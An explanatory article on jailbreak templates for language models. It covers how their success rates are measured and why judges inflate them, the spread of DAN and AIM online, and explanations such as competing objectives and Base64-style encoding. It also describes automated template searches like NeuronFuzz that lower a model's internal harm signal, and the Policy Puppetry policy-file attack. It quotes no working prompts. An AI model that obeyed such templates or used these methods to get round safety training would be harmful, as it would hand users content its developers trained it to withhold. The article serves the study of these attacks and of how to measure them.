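# Jailbreak templates: reusable prompts with a slot for any request, and how far they transfer

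## What a jailbreak template is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak template is reusable text with a slot for almost any request, which is called the payload. Because the rest of the text stays the same, one person can write a template and post it, and others can use it without understanding why it works.

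That reuse is why researchers study templates separately from one-off prompts. A template might expose a whole class of bad answers on several models, where a one-off prompt exposes only one, or it might work only on its author's favourite examples. Researchers have to measure a template's success rate to find out which, and these rates are less reliable than they look. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested one science-fiction template on three models and got an average success rate of 66%, 37% or 0%, depending on which of three methods they used to count successes.

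### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection. At that stage it has no trained habit of refusing, and it will continue a dangerous question much as it continues a harmless one. It learns to refuse in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate example exchanges, some of which pair harmful requests with refusals. In a further stage, whole replies are scored or compared, and the model is trained to favour the better ones. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, followed a published recipe of this type, with safety examples in the fine-tuning stage and preference training afterwards.

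The model learns a boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI traditionally trained models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent the prompt reveals, an approach they call brittle. Such training focuses on when to refuse and much less on what an unsafe answer contains, so a model may refuse a blunt request but give the same information when the wording leaves the purpose unclear. A template can exploit this by changing the text around the payload, so that the whole prompt looks different even though the payload stays word for word the same.

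OpenAI's newer method, which the company built into GPT-5, grades the answer instead. During reinforcement learning each reply gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h · s

A clearly unsafe reply gets no credit, however useful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. The model can still score well by declining the dangerous part of a request and offering general information or a safer alternative. This is probably better for users, but it makes jailbreaks harder to count, because such a reply neither refuses nor complies. A test that labels every reply as either a refusal or compliance will misclassify some of these.

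Refusal training is also only one layer of defense. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, an article on the International AI Safety Report, describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs after release. A filter that is itself a model is called a safeguard classifier. A classifier may still block a template that gets past the refusal training, so a result on a downloaded model without these filters does not establish how well the template works on a commercial product built around that model.

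### Template, slot and payload

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a jailbreak attack on a prompt as a transformation: it takes a base request and returns a different prompt. A template is the case where one transformation serves for every request. Call the payload x and the template T. The prompt that reaches the model is then T(x). For a fixed template, the simplest kind, this is just

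T(x) = a + x + b

where a is the text before the slot, b is the text after it, and neither depends on x.

For example, let a be "Answer the question below in at most fifty words." and let b be "End with the word 'done'." If the payload x is "How long should I boil an egg?", T(x) is a, then the question, then b. If the payload changes to "How do I prune a rose?", a and b stay the same. This template does not disguise the request and would not affect whether a model refuses it. A real jailbreak template has the same structure, but a and b are chosen to make the model less likely to refuse.

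A one-off prompt is written around a single request, with details that fit only that request, so removing the request leaves nothing worth reusing. Some automated attacks produce such prompts in bulk. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until another model answers it, so each request gets its own text and only the procedure is reusable. Embedded templates fall between fixed templates and one-off prompts, because their text changes with each payload to spread the payload through it.

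Separating the template T from the request x also lets researchers ask which of them explains a jailbreak's success. HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models, includes 1,212 prompts that each put one of 300 requests into one of 91 templates. From data like this, Chang and colleagues could estimate the strength of a template separately from the difficulty of a request.

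### Attack success rate

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Take a template T, a model M and a set X of n payloads. Send each T(x) to the model, and let a judge J return 1 if the reply complies with the payload and 0 if it does not. Then

ASR(T, M, X) = (1/n) · Σ J(xᵢ, M(T(xᵢ)))

with the sum running over all n payloads. The judge compares the reply with x and not with T(x). Fifty polite words about kitchens, ending in "done", would follow the inert template above perfectly and still leave the egg question unanswered.

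The denominator is the number of payloads. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the name misleads here, because it suggests a share of attacks. The difference matters once testers try each payload several times and count it as a success if any reply passes. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can fail nine times and work on the tenth. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

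1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which one attempt works 1% of the time, so at least one of 90 attempts works about 60% of the time, even though the attack itself is no better. Their science-fiction template, DeepInception, also scored higher with more attempts. On Vicuna, a small model that anyone can download, its score rose from 32% with one reply per request to 66% with five.

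Repeated attempts can produce much of this success without a template. The same team sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, with no template. With one reply each, none succeeded. With 100 replies each, half succeeded at least once according to a judge that scores the content of the answers, and about 42% did according to the researchers' own informal reading. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests, at a setting that makes the model's word choice unusually random, and 83% of the requests succeeded on the 7B version of Llama 2. An earlier study had reported 88% on that model for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, also with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact. But an ASR from repeated attempts means little without the ASR for the bare requests over the same number of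 attempts.

The payload set can also make the ASR misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues read those 160 requests and found many that do not violate a provider's rules under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Answering an acceptable request breaks no rule but still raises the ASR.

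### Three things that can change

Transfer means that a template works outside the conditions its author made it for. T stays fixed, and something else moves.

Payload transfer is the extent to which a template tuned on a few requests also works on requests its creator never tried. A prompt without any payload transfer is hardly a template. The most transferable kind, the universal jailbreak, works on most payloads in a domain, though there is no agreed threshold for "most" and each study sets its own.

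The task can change too. A template written to get answers in a chat window might be put into the instructions of an agent, a model that can send email or run programs. Success then depends on what the agent does rather than what the model writes, so the judge has to change as well. Because the two ASRs measure different things, a drop from 80% to 40% does not mean that the template became half as strong.

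Model transfer keeps the payloads and the task the same and changes M. Security researchers usually call this a "transfer attack". Chouldechova and colleagues use the term when the jailbreak was developed on a different system from the one being tested. Their notation also separates the prompts used in development from those used in testing, which raises the question of transfer across payloads. Evidence for one kind of transfer doesn't establish another, since a template could work on nine payloads in ten on one model and on none on the next.

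### What the judge counts

Everything so far depends on the judge, J. The judge can be a person, but studies produce thousands of replies and people are slow, so most studies use a program. The crudest method is keyword matching, which counts a reply as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. This takes almost no compute and anyone can reproduce it, but it can count a reply as a success even when the reply doesn't help with the request.

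Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed how much damage this had done. One earlier paper had claimed 43% success against GPT-4 simply by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and read the complete replies, most were vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, gives a language model the original request, the reply and a set of scoring instructions. The scoring model marks whether the reply refused (1 or 0) and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1,

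score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A reply rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875 after each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A reply that promises to help but contains no useful information gets a 1 on both, so it scores zero, the same as a refusal, although keyword matching would count it as a complete success.

Souly and colleagues paid five labellers to rate 1,361 replies from four models to 17 jailbreaks, then compared automated scores with the human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored replies 0.484 higher than the labellers did on average, and a widely used GPT-4 judge scored them 0.208 higher. StrongREJECT was off by 0.012, and HarmBench's classifier, released at about the same time, by 0.013, so most but not all of the judges then in use inflated scores. The researchers then ran 37 jailbreaks on 313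 forbidden requests, and most scored far below what their inventors had reported.

Part of the reason, separate from the judges, is that jailbreaks seem to make models worse at answering. The researchers tried the same 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so only the quality of its answers could change. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals on other models tended to produce the poorest answers on Dolphin. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions when the researchers wrapped them in those jailbreaks. An attacker may therefore face a trade-off, because text that gets a payload past the safety training can also make the model's answer worse.

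Judges still disagree when newer models are tested. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, translation into rarely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases under keyword matching, 62.7% under a trained classifier and 2.7% under a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. The explanation is that, of 50 final replies they inspected from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The StrongREJECT-style judge was not always stricter than the classifier. For DeepInception, it found a 37% success rate, while the classifier found no successes. The StrongREJECT-style judge's results can't be treated as ground truth either, because it runs on a different model from the original and nobody has checked it against human labels in this setting. The study also covers only 50 requests and three small models.

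*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. JADES, a newer judge that splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, was the most accurate on both sets (92.3% and 95.2%). StrongREJECT came second on both (89.5% and 93.0%). One of the two data sets comes from the makers of JADES, so that result calls for some caution, but JADES also led on the other.

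A judge can have high accuracy even when many of the successes it reports are false. On the harder set, 330 replies with no outright refusals, the human labels marked 73 as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, reached 85.5% accuracy. Based on Mu's percentages, it flagged 85 replies as successes, was wrong about 30 of them, and missed 18 real successes. Its ASR would be 26%, close to the true 22%, but more than a third of the successes it counted are false.

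Errors of this sort do not cancel out when researchers compare two models or two templates. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

(true positive rate) × α + (false positive rate) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true attack success rate, α = 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for example, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one model, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other. Comparisons between templates can be skewed in the same way. If a template produces long, theatrical replies, the judge may wrongly count more of its failures as successes than it would for a plain template, which makes the template look stronger than it is.

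### One template or several

An attacker can switch between templates. Suppose a developer had trained a model to refuse every question about cooking, and a tester tried three templates on four payloads. In this invented table, 1 marks a success.

| | Boil an egg | Bake bread | Brew tea | Cook rice | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Template B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
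| Template C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| At least one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

The mean ASR is 33%, the best template's ASR is 50%, and the union, meaning the share of payloads on which at least one template works, is 75%. If template C had succeeded on bread instead of tea, all three ASRs would be the same, but the union would fall to 50%. A reader therefore cannot calculate the union from the ASRs alone and needs the results for each payload, which papers often leave out.

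In the StrongREJECT tests the gap was wide. The best single jailbreak had a mean score of about 0.74 on each of three models, while choosing the best of all 37 for each request gave 0.95 or more. (These are average quality scores, not success rates, and picking the highest of 37 scores rewards luck as well as strength.)

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that papers should routinely report the union, which they call union coverage. One of their experiments used PAIR with three "templates" on 100 HarmBench requests. These templates are instructions telling the attacking model to try role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. The attacking model then writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. The target receives a different prompt for every request and every round, so none of the three is a slot template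 in the sense of T(x).

With three rounds of refinement, the best single template succeeded on 69% of requests against Mistral-7B-Instruct and 75% against Qwen3-0.6B, both small models with public weights. The three templates averaged 59.0% against Mistral and 66.7% against Qwen, and at least one of them succeeded on 88% and 93% of requests, respectively. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates break different requests, so a defender who looks only at the best template's success rate will substantially underestimate the exposure.

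The second half of that seems right, but the first is weaker than it looks. If each template's successes had fallen on the 100 requests at random, independently of the other two, the unions would have been roughly 93% and 96%. The actual unions are a little lower, so the three templates' successes overlapped slightly more than they would by chance, as one would expect if some requests are easier than others. The union also included three times as many attempts as any single template had. Maple and colleagues did not run the best template three times to see how much of the gap the extra attempts alone would close.

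## Role-play templates shared online, and programs that search for new ones

Ordinary users wrote the first widely used jailbreak templates and began posting them on Reddit and Discord after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The best known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The user asks the model to play a character of that name and repeats in several ways that the character has no rules. Some versions added a game in which the character loses points for refusing. AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", is another fixed template that works in much the same way with a different character.

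Researchers soon collected these templates and tested them. From 2023 they also wrote programs that use such templates as raw material for new ones.

### How the templates spread

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN prompt in the collection appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Jailbreaks usually reached the websites last, on average 23 days after they were first posted elsewhere, but in September 2023 the websites became the main source of new ones.

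Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% posted only one. But 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The most active, on Discord, posted 36 prompts over 250 days and moved on from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Some users tried to avoid detection. One family of templates took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found posts asking members not to share it on public sites.

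The researchers grouped the prompts by similar wording to trace families, and found 131 groups. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts and lasted 42 days on average, while the eleven larger groups lasted 208 days. One group, whose most distinctive words include "aim" and "niccolo", ran from March to December 2023.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the large groups may have lasted because their templates worked and users dropped the rest. Their tests support this only weakly. On GPT-3.5, templates from the eleven large groups had an average ASR of 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for a random sample of 129 templates from the small groups. Sixteen of those 129 scored above 95%. A rarely shared template can work about as well as a popular one, so a developer who blocks only the popular ones will miss some of the most effective.

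### Two early tests

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examines 78 templates from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users voted on which ones worked. Three of the researchers sorted the templates into ten patterns, which fall under three types. In "pretending", the user changes the setting of the conversation but still asks for the answer. In "attention shifting", the user turns the request into a different task, such as continuing a text. In "privilege escalation", the user claims that the model is in a mode where its rules do not apply. A template can belong to more than one type, and 76 of the 78 involved pretending.

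Later researchers have not all adopted this scheme. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), which classified 448 prompts from similar sources, has a separate category for prompts that combine several strategies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, matches pretending to one of its own categories but splits attention shifting across several.

Liu and colleagues wrote 40 questions, five for each of eight uses that OpenAI prohibited. They put every question into every template and sent each resulting prompt five times to GPT-3.5 and five times to GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. They judged the replies by hand. The templates succeeded 87.2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 74.6% on GPT-4. (One passage in the paper lists 87.2% as the GPT-4 rate, but the paper's counts show that it is the GPT-3.5 rate.) Without a template, the same questions succeeded 29.0% of the time on GPT-4.

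That comparison understates the templates' effect. In two of the eight categories, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, neither model refused anything, with or without a template. Without those two categories, the success rate on GPT-4 rises from 5% for bare questions to 66% with a template.

The same two categories inflate the success rates of the older DAN versions. DAN 9.0 succeeded in all 200 attempts, DAN 7.0 in 196 and DAN 5.0 in 93. Fifty of each 200 attempts fell in the unrestricted categories, so DAN 5.0 succeeded in 43 of the 150 attempts in restricted categories, or 29%. Liu and colleagues interpret the trend as an arms race, in which OpenAI learned to block old versions and users wrote new ones. This is plausible, but they did not test DAN 5.0 on an older ChatGPT, so it may have been a weaker template from the start.

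Their ranking of patterns needs even more caution because, judging by the counts, the highest and lowest figures each come from two templates. Templates that simulate an already jailbroken model ranked first, at 93.5%, and templates written as a computer program ranked last, at 69.0%.

Shen and colleagues ran a larger test. They took five templates from each of the eleven large groups and 390 questions in 13 prohibited categories, and tried every combination five times, which comes to 107,250 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the researchers reviewed them. They used six models:

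| Model | Bare question | Average template | Most effective template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

Users wrote most of these templates for ChatGPT (on one large website, 90% of jailbreaks named GPT-3.5 as their target), yet the best ones also worked on models from four other developers. This is early evidence of model transfer, but the results for two of those models add little to it. Dolly answered most prohibited questions even without a template, and Vicuna may have inherited some weaknesses from the safety-trained model whose output it was trained on.

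The average template was much weaker than the best one. On PaLM 2, it raised the share of questions answered by less than three percentage points over asking without a template. On political lobbying, it lowered GPT-3.5's answer rate from 97% to 90%. Shen and colleagues read the replies and found that models sometimes refused tasks that didn't suit the character they were playing. One refused to write campaign emails because its role was to satisfy men's desires. Templates raised the answer rate most on topics the model had learned to refuse. On illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5% of questions without a template, 52% with an average template and all of them with the best.

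### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

These tests show that role-play worked but not why. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways in which safety training fails.

Wei and colleagues explain some jailbreaks by what they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. Most prompts let it do all three, but these jailbreaks force it to choose. One example tells the model to begin its reply with an eager sentence. The instruction looks harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. In the text from which the model first learned language, a refusal rarely follows such a sentence, so the model goes on to answer. When the researchers replaced the sentence with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers,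 which suggests that the jailbreak depended on what the opening said. They explain DAN in the same way. Its dense instructions about the character make use of the model's training to follow instructions, and it asks for replies that open with the character's name, which makes a refusal a less natural continuation.

The other failure mode is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a much wider variety of text than its safety training covers, so it can read some kinds of input that it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues used Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read requests in Base64 and answered some that they refused in plain English.

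The two failure modes lead to different predictions about payload transfer. A role-play template leaves the payload in plain words. If it works through competing objectives, the text around the slot pushes the model to answer about equally strongly for every payload, while the push to refuse depends on how heavily the developer trained on that topic. The template should then work on many topics, but least well where the safety training is strongest. The early tests fit this. On GPT-4, Liu and colleagues' templates succeeded on 76% of attempts in the fraud category but only 45% in the category for hate, harassment and violence, although the bare questions almost never worked in either.

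A template that relies on mismatched generalisation has to change the form of the payload as well. In the notation of the previous section, T(x) is no longer a + x + b but

T(x) = a + f(x) + b

where f is the encoding. If safety training never covered that form, the topic should hardly matter, and the template should work on nearly any payload that the model can decode. Its limits should show up across models instead. A model that cannot read the encoding will produce nonsense, and a developer who adds the encoding to the safety training may stop the template for every payload at once.

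Real templates can use both principles, so these predictions are hard to test on the collections from 2023. Wei and colleagues mostly tested whether the principles were useful for building attacks. They wrote new jailbreaks from each one and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, first with 32 requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing or similar to those. They then tried the strongest jailbreaks on 317 other requests, which they did not look at until they had collected all the data. Attacks based on the two principles succeeded on all 32 of the first requests and on over 96% of the requests overall. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, however poor, so the rates would probably be lower under a judge like StrongREJECT.

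The result shows that the two ideas help people find jailbreaks, but not that they explain why jailbreaks work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls them a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons jailbreaks work are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes mismatched generalisation as a form of overfitting, in which the model learns the attack patterns in its safety training data but misses new ones because there is relatively little of that data.

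Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models will not solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from the training goals, not the model's size, and a more capable model can read more kinds of input that its safety training may not cover.

### Searching for a template by program

GPTFuzzer (2023) automated part of the work of thinking up jailbreak templates. Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TemplateFuzz*, credit it with bringing fuzzing to jailbreaks. Fuzzing is an old method of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs and checking for crashes. GPTFuzzer instead checks for answers to requests that the model should have refused. It alters existing templates, tries the results on a model and keeps the most promising for the next round.

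When the goal is a reusable template, the search has a simple objective. Take a model M and a training set of payloads, X_train, and look for the template with the highest average success:

T* = argmax over T of ASR(T, M, X_train)

The score on X_train tends to overstate how well T* works, because the search picked T* for that score. Suppose a program tries 100 templates on 100 payloads, and each template has a 50% chance of working on any payload. If the results are independent, the best template will score about 62% by luck, but only about 50% on new payloads. Researchers therefore need to test T* on payloads and models that the search didn't use.

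Many automated attacks don't aim to produce reusable jailbreak templates, even when their inventors use the word "template". *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) revises a template and a string of characters after it until the pair works on a single request, so, like PAIR, it produces no reusable template. In TemplateFuzz, a "template" is the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking in a chat, and the program changes that formatting instead of a jailbreak text. Its reported 98.2% average success on twelve open models is therefore not evidence about templates like DAN.

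TurboFuzzLLM, a successor to GPTFuzzer, changed how the program alters templates and chooses among them. It kept the approach's basic weakness of learning only from the model's replies. If a model refuses 999 candidates out of 1,000, the program has almost no information to guide its search, because a candidate that nearly worked looks the same as a hopeless one.

### NeuronFuzz

Xu, Roslan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronFuzz*, get around this by looking inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, its internal units take on numerical values, and these differ between harmful and harmless requests. The researchers trained a small classifier to turn some of these values into an alarm score A between 0 and 1, where a high score means that the model's internal state looks as it does for a harmful request. To keep the classifier from simply learning what jailbreaks look like, they included pairs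 in which the same template held a harmful payload and a harmless one. The search then looks for a template that lowers the average alarm:

T* = argmin over T of (1/n) · Σ A(T(xᵢ))

The alarm score is available before the model writes anything, and it can distinguish between two candidates that the model would refuse. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that refuses almost every request in the old templates, a search using only success or failure as feedback found a working template for 4% of requests. Ranking candidates by the alarm score raised this to 21%, and also using the score to guide the edits raised it to 99%. The program ran a separate search for each request, so these figures measure how well it searches, not how well one template works across requests.

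The method uses low alarm as a proxy for success, so it depends on how closely the two are correlated. Xu and colleagues put 4,000 harmful requests into templates and divided the resulting prompts into ten bands by alarm score. On three models, the bands with lower alarm had higher success rates, with rank correlations between −0.93 and −0.98. Averaging within bands removes much of the noise, so the correlation for individual prompts is surely weaker. The other two models, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Gemma 4 model from Google, produced too few successes for this check. The method is most needed on these two models, where the main evidence that low alarm predicts success is that the search worked.

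For reusable templates, Xu and colleagues started with 64 texts from Jailbreak Chat, the site that Liu and colleagues had used in 2023. They searched on two models at once, GPT-OSS-20B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tried the resulting templates unchanged on other models. Two safeguard classifiers judged every reply, and people decided when the two disagreed. The best template, meaning the one with the lowest alarm on the two source models, had an average ASR of 69.6% on eight other downloadable models. For 92.6% of requests, at least one template from a set of five succeeded. Requests without a template succeeded at most 8% of the time. Xu and colleagues chose the best template without using its results on the eight target models, which makes the 69.6% more believable.

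The averages on six models that they reached through commercial services were lower, 44.1% for the best template and 60.0% for the set of five, and they hide a wide split:

| Model | Best template | At least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 85.2% | 98.2% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 66.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 53.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24.6% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.6% | 28.8% |
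| Grok-4.5 | 17.2% | 28.6% |

No model is near the average of 44.1%, except arguably DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The five templates also seem to work on many of the same requests. If each worked on 17.2% of requests to Grok-4.5 independently of the others, at least one would work on about 61%, but the actual figure is 28.6%. Some of the gap may arise because the other four templates are weaker than the best one, but templates found by the same search probably also work and fail on similar requests.

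Templates seem to transfer better to new requests than to new models. Xu and colleagues searched for templates using requests from the StrongREJECT set, then tried the same templates on 100 requests from HarmBench. On the three models not used in the search, the average attack success rate was 61% on HarmBench and 62% on StrongREJECT.

The templates also worked unchanged on models that accept images. In one task, the researchers turned 100 harmful HarmBench instructions into images and asked five such models to answer the question in each image. Average success rose from 1.6% without a template to 64.4% with the best template and 85.8% with the set of five templates. In the other task, they asked the models to describe 100 unsafe images, and success rose from 3.6% to 74.8% and 93.0%, respectively. In both tasks, the template's slot held only an ordinary sentence, and the harmful content was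 in the image. A template found using only text can therefore weaken refusals of harmful content in images. But describing an unsafe image is a milder failure than giving harmful instructions, and all five models were open.

### What a fixed set of open models can show

Open models suit this research because anyone can download the same version years later and repeat the test, no hidden filter interferes, and a method like NeuronFuzz needs access to a model's internals. If a template found by searching on two open models also works on eight others, it clearly exploits something more general than a quirk of those two.

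The 69.6% is an average over eight models that Xu and colleagues chose, with individual results from 43.8% to 85.8%, so it does not predict the result on other models. The commercial group is also a limited selection, with six models, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two are from DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, so the contrast between "open" and "proprietary" is partly one of size and access. Where a model can either reason at length first or answer directly, the researchers switched the reasoning off to save time, so a user who leaves it on may get a different result.

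The choice of source models also biases the results slightly. Xu and colleagues compared several combinations and kept the pair whose templates transferred best to three test models. Two of those test models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are also targets in the main results, so their scores are probably a little too high, though two models out of fourteen cannot account for the overall pattern. In the same comparison, adding a third source model unexpectedly made transfer much worse, and success on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 68% to 29%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the three models pulled the search in conflicting directions.

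A fixed set also doesn't account for changes over time. A downloaded model stays the same, but a company can update its product the week after a template appears.

### Where the old templates stand

An update to ChatGPT made the major templates much less effective. Shen and colleagues repeated their 2023 test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, and the templates' average ASR was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Bare questions succeeded about 41% of the time on all three, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the topics. The November version also refused when the researchers put a harmless arithmetic problem into the failed templates. They suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacts to the template itself. Whatever the change was, it did not generalise well. Altering a tenth of the words in the best template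 raised its ASR from 47.7% to 85.7%, as mismatched generalisation would predict for a defence that has learned particular texts.

AIM also did badly in a recent test. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, tested it in October 2026 on four diffusion language models, which fill in a reply full of blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On HarmBench requests, AIM scored 0% on three models and 26.0% on the fourth. Requests sent without a template scored 17.7%, 16.7% and 0% on the first three and 29.0% on the fourth, so AIM never raised the score, and on two models it reduced it to zero. The models may have seen AIM or similar prompts in safety training, or they may be too small to keep up a long role-play. All four are research models that work differently from ordinary chat models, so the result is weak evidence about how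 AIM would do on a current commercial product.

Xu and colleagues used 64 Jailbreak Chat texts as starting material. Unaltered, these texts scored 36% on Gemma-3-4B, 25% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 18% on a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all released between July 2024 and March 2025. They barely worked on two later models, scoring 0% on GPT-OSS-20B (August 2025) and 4% on the small Gemma 4 model (April 2026). Five small models are too few to establish a trend, but the drop is consistent with developers now training against well-known templates.

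The old wording seems to be losing effectiveness faster than the approach behind it. The NeuronFuzz search edited those same templates, and most of its edits changed only a few words or punctuation marks. After the edits, at least one of the best five templates succeeded on 90% or more of the requests to GPT-OSS-20B.

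## Requests placed inside documents, configuration files and forms

Some templates put the payload inside a document and ask the model to fill in a missing part, summarise the text, criticise it or predict what a program would do with it. These templates change the task, whereas a role-play template usually keeps the payload as a question and changes the character who answers it. A model that refuses to answer a question may still write the answer as one field in a form.

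An early test, *Hide Your Malicious Goal Into Benign Narratives* (2024), put 100 harmful requests inside harmless articles and tried 50 versions of each on four models. The share of requests that succeeded at least once levelled off at about 45% on GPT-4 and Llama 2. This is weak evidence that the articles helped, because Chouldechova and colleagues got most bare requests past a Llama 2 model with the same number of tries, though under different conditions. Later studies of document formats report rates above 80% on newer models with far fewer tries, so repeated tries alone are less likely to explain those results.

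### Why the format might matter

The model may have learned to refuse mostly from ordinary questions and seen few harmful requests in that format during safety training. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation. If so, any format that safety training missed should work, whatever the document says about its author or purpose.

The formatting task may also compete with refusal. Training rewards a model for filling in forms and predicting program outputs completely and in the right layout. The harmful text would then be a by-product of a job that looks technical. This is close to what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives. If this explanation is right, a demanding structure should work better than a trivial one in an equally unusual format.

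Another possible explanation is that the text resembles something the model has learned to treat as authoritative. Companies that build products on a model give it instructions in a system prompt, which users normally don't see, and developers train models to rank these instructions above what users type. A prompt that looks like a system prompt might gain some of its authority, and one that looks like a research paper might be treated as a reliable source. If so, changing the apparent source of a document should change the success rate even when its layout stays the same.

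More than one of these explanations could be true, and a policy file could work for all of these reasons at once. To tell them apart, a tester has to change one feature at a time.

### Policy Puppetry

The best-known template of this kind is Policy Puppetry, from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI systems. *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs* (McCauley, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), a blog post the company published on 24 April 2025, describes prompts that look like policy files, the structured text in which software stores its settings and rules. The researchers give the trusted-text explanation, that the prompt works when the model interprets it as policy, which can then override both the system prompt and the safety training.

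The post claims that one template works on every model tested, and that for a given payload, a single finished prompt works on almost all of them unchanged. Its table lists 21 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and marks 18 as "Yes" and three as "Yes (with minor adjustments)". Those three are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, all of which reason at length before answering.

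The adjustments were to the payload x, while the template T around it stayed the same. McCauley and colleagues also describe the payloads for o1 and Gemini 2.5 as "quite a bit more complex", which doesn't sound minor. The result is therefore evidence that the template transfers to these models only if someone rewrites the request for each one.

The post includes screenshots of successes on seven systems but doesn't give a success rate for any model. It also doesn't say how many payloads the researchers tried, how many attempts they made, who judged the replies or how often the same requests succeeded without the template. A "Yes" could therefore mean that the template nearly always works or that it worked once. Suppose a template worked one time in ten on every model, and the testers tried it 50 independent times on each. It would then get a "Yes" on all 21 models about 90% of the time.

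The post also can't establish how much the policy format contributes. The version that the researchers tested on all 21 models adds role-play and encodes the payload, and both techniques had worked without a policy file in 2023. The researchers did not report results for the same content written as ordinary prose. They write that a strict XML layout is unnecessary and that a version of about 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) still transfers well, but they give no figures for either claim.

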